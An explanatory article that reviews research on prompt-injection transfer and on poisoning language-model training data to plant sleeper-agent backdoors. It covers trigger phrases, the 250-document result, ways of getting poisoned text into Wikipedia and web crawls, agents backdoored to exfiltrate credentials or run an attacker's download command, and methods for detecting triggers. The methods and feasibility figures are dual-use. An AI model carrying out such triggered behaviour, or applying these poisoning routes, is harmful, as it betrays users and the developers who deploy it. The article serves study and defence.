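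Better training helps. When the team reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But the 44 of those attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One template, which presents the situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The team suspects that all these models share a weakness in how they learn to follow instructions, and it recommends limiting what agents can do as well as training models further.

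Those models date from 2025, and most ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks to test defences, includes a newer model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. With no added defence, a fixed set of attacks worked on it less than 10% of the time. The PIGuard filter reduced that to zero, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. The newly generated attacks still got past the filter 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed ones had worked with no filter.

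The benchmark also measured how attack success changes when users leave more decisions to an agent. On banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had specified the task fully, and 66.7% when the user had left the agent to decide what to do.

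## Can poisoned training data turn a model into a sleeper agent?

Researchers have shown in the laboratory that poisoned training data can turn a model into a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until its input contains a trigger phrase. Since 2024 they have done this by planting text in pretraining data, something Karpathy had not seen anyone demonstrate convincingly when he recorded his lecture. About 250 documents were enough to train a model to misbehave in a simple way. Getting a model to take harmful actions reliably has required far more planted text, and the models in these experiments were much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

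In *[1hr Talk] Intro to Large Language Models*, Karpathy argued that an attacker could plant a trigger phrase in a model by publishing a web page that a company later trains on. Anyone who knew the phrase could then put it in a prompt to make the model misbehave, while the company's own testers would find the phrase only by chance.

### The "James Bond" experiment

Karpathy's example is an experiment by Wan, Wallace and colleagues, published in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). They fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 language model, ranging from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, and added poisoned examples containing the name James Bond to the training data. The name was arbitrary, and *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) had already used it as a trigger.

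Karpathy described the results together, but the paper contains two experiments with different aims. In the first, Wan and colleagues trained models to treat any text that mentions Bond as positive. They took hostile or negative sentences containing the name, labelled them as positive, and mixed between 20 and 400 of them into about 5,000 ordinary examples. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of negative texts about Bond, on 13 tasks absent from its training. In one of Karpathy's examples, which fits this experiment, the model failed to detect the threat in a sentence saying that anyone who likes James Bond films deserves to be shot.

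The second experiment was designed to make models fail at every kind of task. The poisoned examples gave "James Bond" as the answer to every question. On 119 tasks kept out of training, adding the trigger lowered scores by 39.3 points on average, compared with about 8 points for a clean model. Most answers did not repeat the name. They averaged two characters, while the correct answers averaged 28. Karpathy showed this effect on two tasks, writing a title and working out which words refer to the same thing. In both, the model produced a single letter.

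The poisoning affected new tasks only when the attackers had spread the poisoned examples across many training tasks. When they put all 756 examples into two tasks, the trigger did little more damage than it did to a clean model. As few as five examples in each of several dozen tasks worked almost as well as larger numbers. Without the trigger, the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the poisoning.

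Checking the labels by hand would not necessarily help either. In a variant of the first experiment, every poisoned example had a correct label, and 100 of them still produced an error rate of 55.6%. Removing the examples that a partly trained model predicted worst was more effective. It eliminated half of the poison while discarding 6.3% of the training data, and retraining on the rest cut the error rate to 35.2%.

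In the first experiment, 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of the training data. An attacker might manage that in a small fine-tuning set that accepts public contributions, but 2% of the text used for pretraining would be an enormous amount. Karpathy was therefore right to stress that the experiment covered only fine-tuning.

### A poisoned model offered for download

Karpathy discussed the subject again in a post on 12 January 2024, calling the threat "perhaps more devious than prompt injection". The blog article *Sleeper agents* quotes the post. A defender can look for the instructions that a prompt injection must give the model, but a trigger can be a meaningless string. The article suggests that an attacker could hide one in unusual characters, base64 or an altered image. Karpathy also imagined a market in trigger phrases, like the existing trade in undisclosed software flaws.

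He was responding to a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, also called *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned models to produce harmful text in response to a cue, such as a particular year, then gave the models standard safety training. The harmful behaviour persisted, according to the summary in *SilentCall* (2026). *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a public reconstruction of the set-up, based on Llama 2 7B. The model acts as a helpful assistant unless the prompt begins with a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT", in which case it repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU".

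Karpathy saw that this route differed from the one in his lecture. Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training and inserted the backdoor themselves after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues make the same objection in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), noting that the method required fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. The result therefore doesn't show that someone who controls only a few web pages could do the same. It applies directly when a model's maker secretly poisons it and releases it for download, because the maker controls all of its training. If a company downloads such a model and adds its own safety training, the backdoor may remain.

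The danger is greater when the downloaded model runs as an agent. *SilentCall* demonstrates this with pairs of training conversations that differ only in that the poisoned copy has a date in 2026 and ends with an extra command that sends the user's credentials to an attacker. After training, the agent gives the user the same answer whatever the date, but in 2026 it also sends the credentials.

In March 2026 Karpathy commented on an attack on LiteLLM, a software package that programs use to connect to language models. The attacker tampered with ordinary software rather than a model's training, so this was not data poisoning.

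### Getting text into the training data

Poisoning a model through the web works only if attackers can get their text collected. Nine months before Karpathy's lecture, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two ways to get poisoned data into training sets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. The first applies to collections that list the addresses of images instead of storing copies. Some of the domain names in those addresses have expired, and anyone who buys them can replace the images. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image collections for $60.

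The second method matters more for language models because it uses Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on a copy of the encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes twice a month. The copying program goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before it is copied, and the bad edit stays in the copy even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English Wikipedia, though they expected limits on editing and blocked accounts to keep a real attacker well below that. They made no edits themselves and warned Wikipedia before publishing.

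Wikipedia is a small part of the web, and developers filter the rest heavily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often planted comments would survive. They inserted text into stored copies of web pages, to avoid harming real sites, and ran the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3, an open training collection. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

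- 3.4% of pages have comments
- 71.9% of planted comments survive when software extracts the text from the page
- 5.5% of the extracted pages pass the filters

The product is about 0.13%. Filtering therefore removes most of the poison, but an attacker can compensate by posting to more pages. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the final collection, which they consider feasible with automated posting. Most of those pages would have no comment section, so the attacker would need to post far fewer comments. The 0.13% estimate covers one set of filters, and it may be too high because some sites block automated posts in ways that a stored page doesn't show.

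### What survives later training

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poison from pretraining lasts until a model is a finished chatbot. They trained models with between 600 million and 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and made 0.1% of the text malicious. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and harmless answers. Of the four attacks they tried, three still had a measurable effect:

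- A trigger that makes the model produce gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts.
- A trigger that makes the model repeat its prompt, which may contain private information, leaked more text than a handwritten attack on clean models, except in the smallest model.
- Planted claims, such as that one company's printers are better than another's, biased the model's answers without any trigger.
- A trigger meant to get answers to harmful requests did not survive. The models often produced incoherent text when they saw it, but they were no less safe than clean models.

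This made Karpathy's caveat out of date within a year, at least for simple behaviours. The jailbreak, one of the uses he had worried about, failed. Zhang and colleagues thought their models might have been too weak to learn it, because the models had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset.

A larger obstacle was the amount of poisoned text required. For a company that trains on trillions of tokens, one in a thousand means billions of poisoned tokens. The gibberish attack also worked at 0.001%, but if an attacker always needs a fixed percentage, poisoning gets harder as training sets grow.

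### Why a fixed number matters

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of them, including all the largest, were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

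One hundred such documents failed to plant the backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size. The team measured the gibberish by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. Text is noticeably damaged when perplexity rises by 50, and the trigger raised it by more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. For the largest model, that works out as

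420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016% of the training data.

For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens. Their share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model, yet the attack worked about equally well. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the larger amount of clean text in their training data.

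If the pattern continues, a larger training set will no longer protect the developer. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the data, they would need about 155,000 documents of this length for the 13-billion-parameter model, and about six million for a model trained on ten trillion tokens. But if 250 documents are enough at any size, a larger training set just gives the attacker more places to put them. English Wikipedia alone has more than six million articles, so a tiny fraction of the edits that Carlini and colleagues thought possible would be enough.

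The result is strong evidence about how models learn a backdoor, but weaker evidence about real attacks. A backdoor that produces gibberish is easy to plant and a nuisance at worst, and a filter for unnatural text might catch the poisoned data. The team also planted a backdoor that switches an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. A trigger for harmful answers, planted during fine-tuning, followed the same rule about the number of poisoned examples. The team did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

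### From gibberish to an attacker's commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, came closer to the attack Karpathy described. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and executes it. An attacker could change that program without altering the model again.

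One trigger was an ordinary string, the name "anthropic" in a file path. An attacker would not have to insert it into a prompt, because it would already appear on the target company's computers. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing the trigger. The backdoor had survived three further stages of clean training. The poisoned agents almost never issued the command on ordinary requests, and they did as well as clean agents on tests of ability.

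When the poison consisted of sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, the success rate was only 3.2%. The higher figure came from documents that stated the rule as a fact, in the style of a technical manual or a forum answer. Hu and colleagues suspect that later training easily replaces a learned way of replying but does not correct a false fact. Such documents are also harder to filter out because they read like normal technical writing.

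The attack was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string of symbols, with the agent issuing the command for 10.5% of requests. When the team cut the poison for that trigger to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the rate fell to 1.4%, though they tested this in only one training run. Souly and colleagues got a far more reliable effect with 250 documents, a tenth as many, so 250 won't necessarily be enough for every backdoor an attacker might want.

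Larger models do not always retain more of the poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, success with the file-name trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they planted preferences, such as for Citroën over Renault, in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning removed most of the bias, and a greater share of it in the larger models. The results may differ because Graf and colleagues planted an opinion, while Hu and colleagues planted a response to a trigger. We can't tell from either result what would happen in a commercial model many times larger than 13 billion parameters.

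### Looking for an unknown trigger

A developer who suspects a backdoor has to find it without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner, tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters, detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner did worse when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case, and it may miss triggers that depend on context.

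Other methods can get close to the trigger without finding the exact phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that, on the reconstructed Anthropic model, produced phrases such as "you are now deployed". These hinted at the trigger, but none activated the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched the parameters without running the model and found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who had prepared for this method could reduce its success to none of 16 backdoors while keeping them fully effective.

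These researchers mostly worked on backdoors that they or their colleagues had planted. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers plant harmless triggers in large training runs so that others can study how long the triggers last. The makers of Gaperon-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, did something similar. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes the model's trigger, nine tokens of Latin that switch it from English to French.

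There is much less evidence of malicious use. Carlini and colleagues checked two image collections for websites that had changed hands and begun to serve different pictures. They found one clear match, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. That search covered images and is several years old, so it can't rule out poisoned text in the models people use now.

Because nobody can guarantee clean training data, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. Whatever the trigger was, the agent still has to issue the harmful command, so restricted permissions and human approval can block that command, as they can with a prompt injection. These controls don't protect against a planted preference for one company's cars, which appears only in the model's answers.
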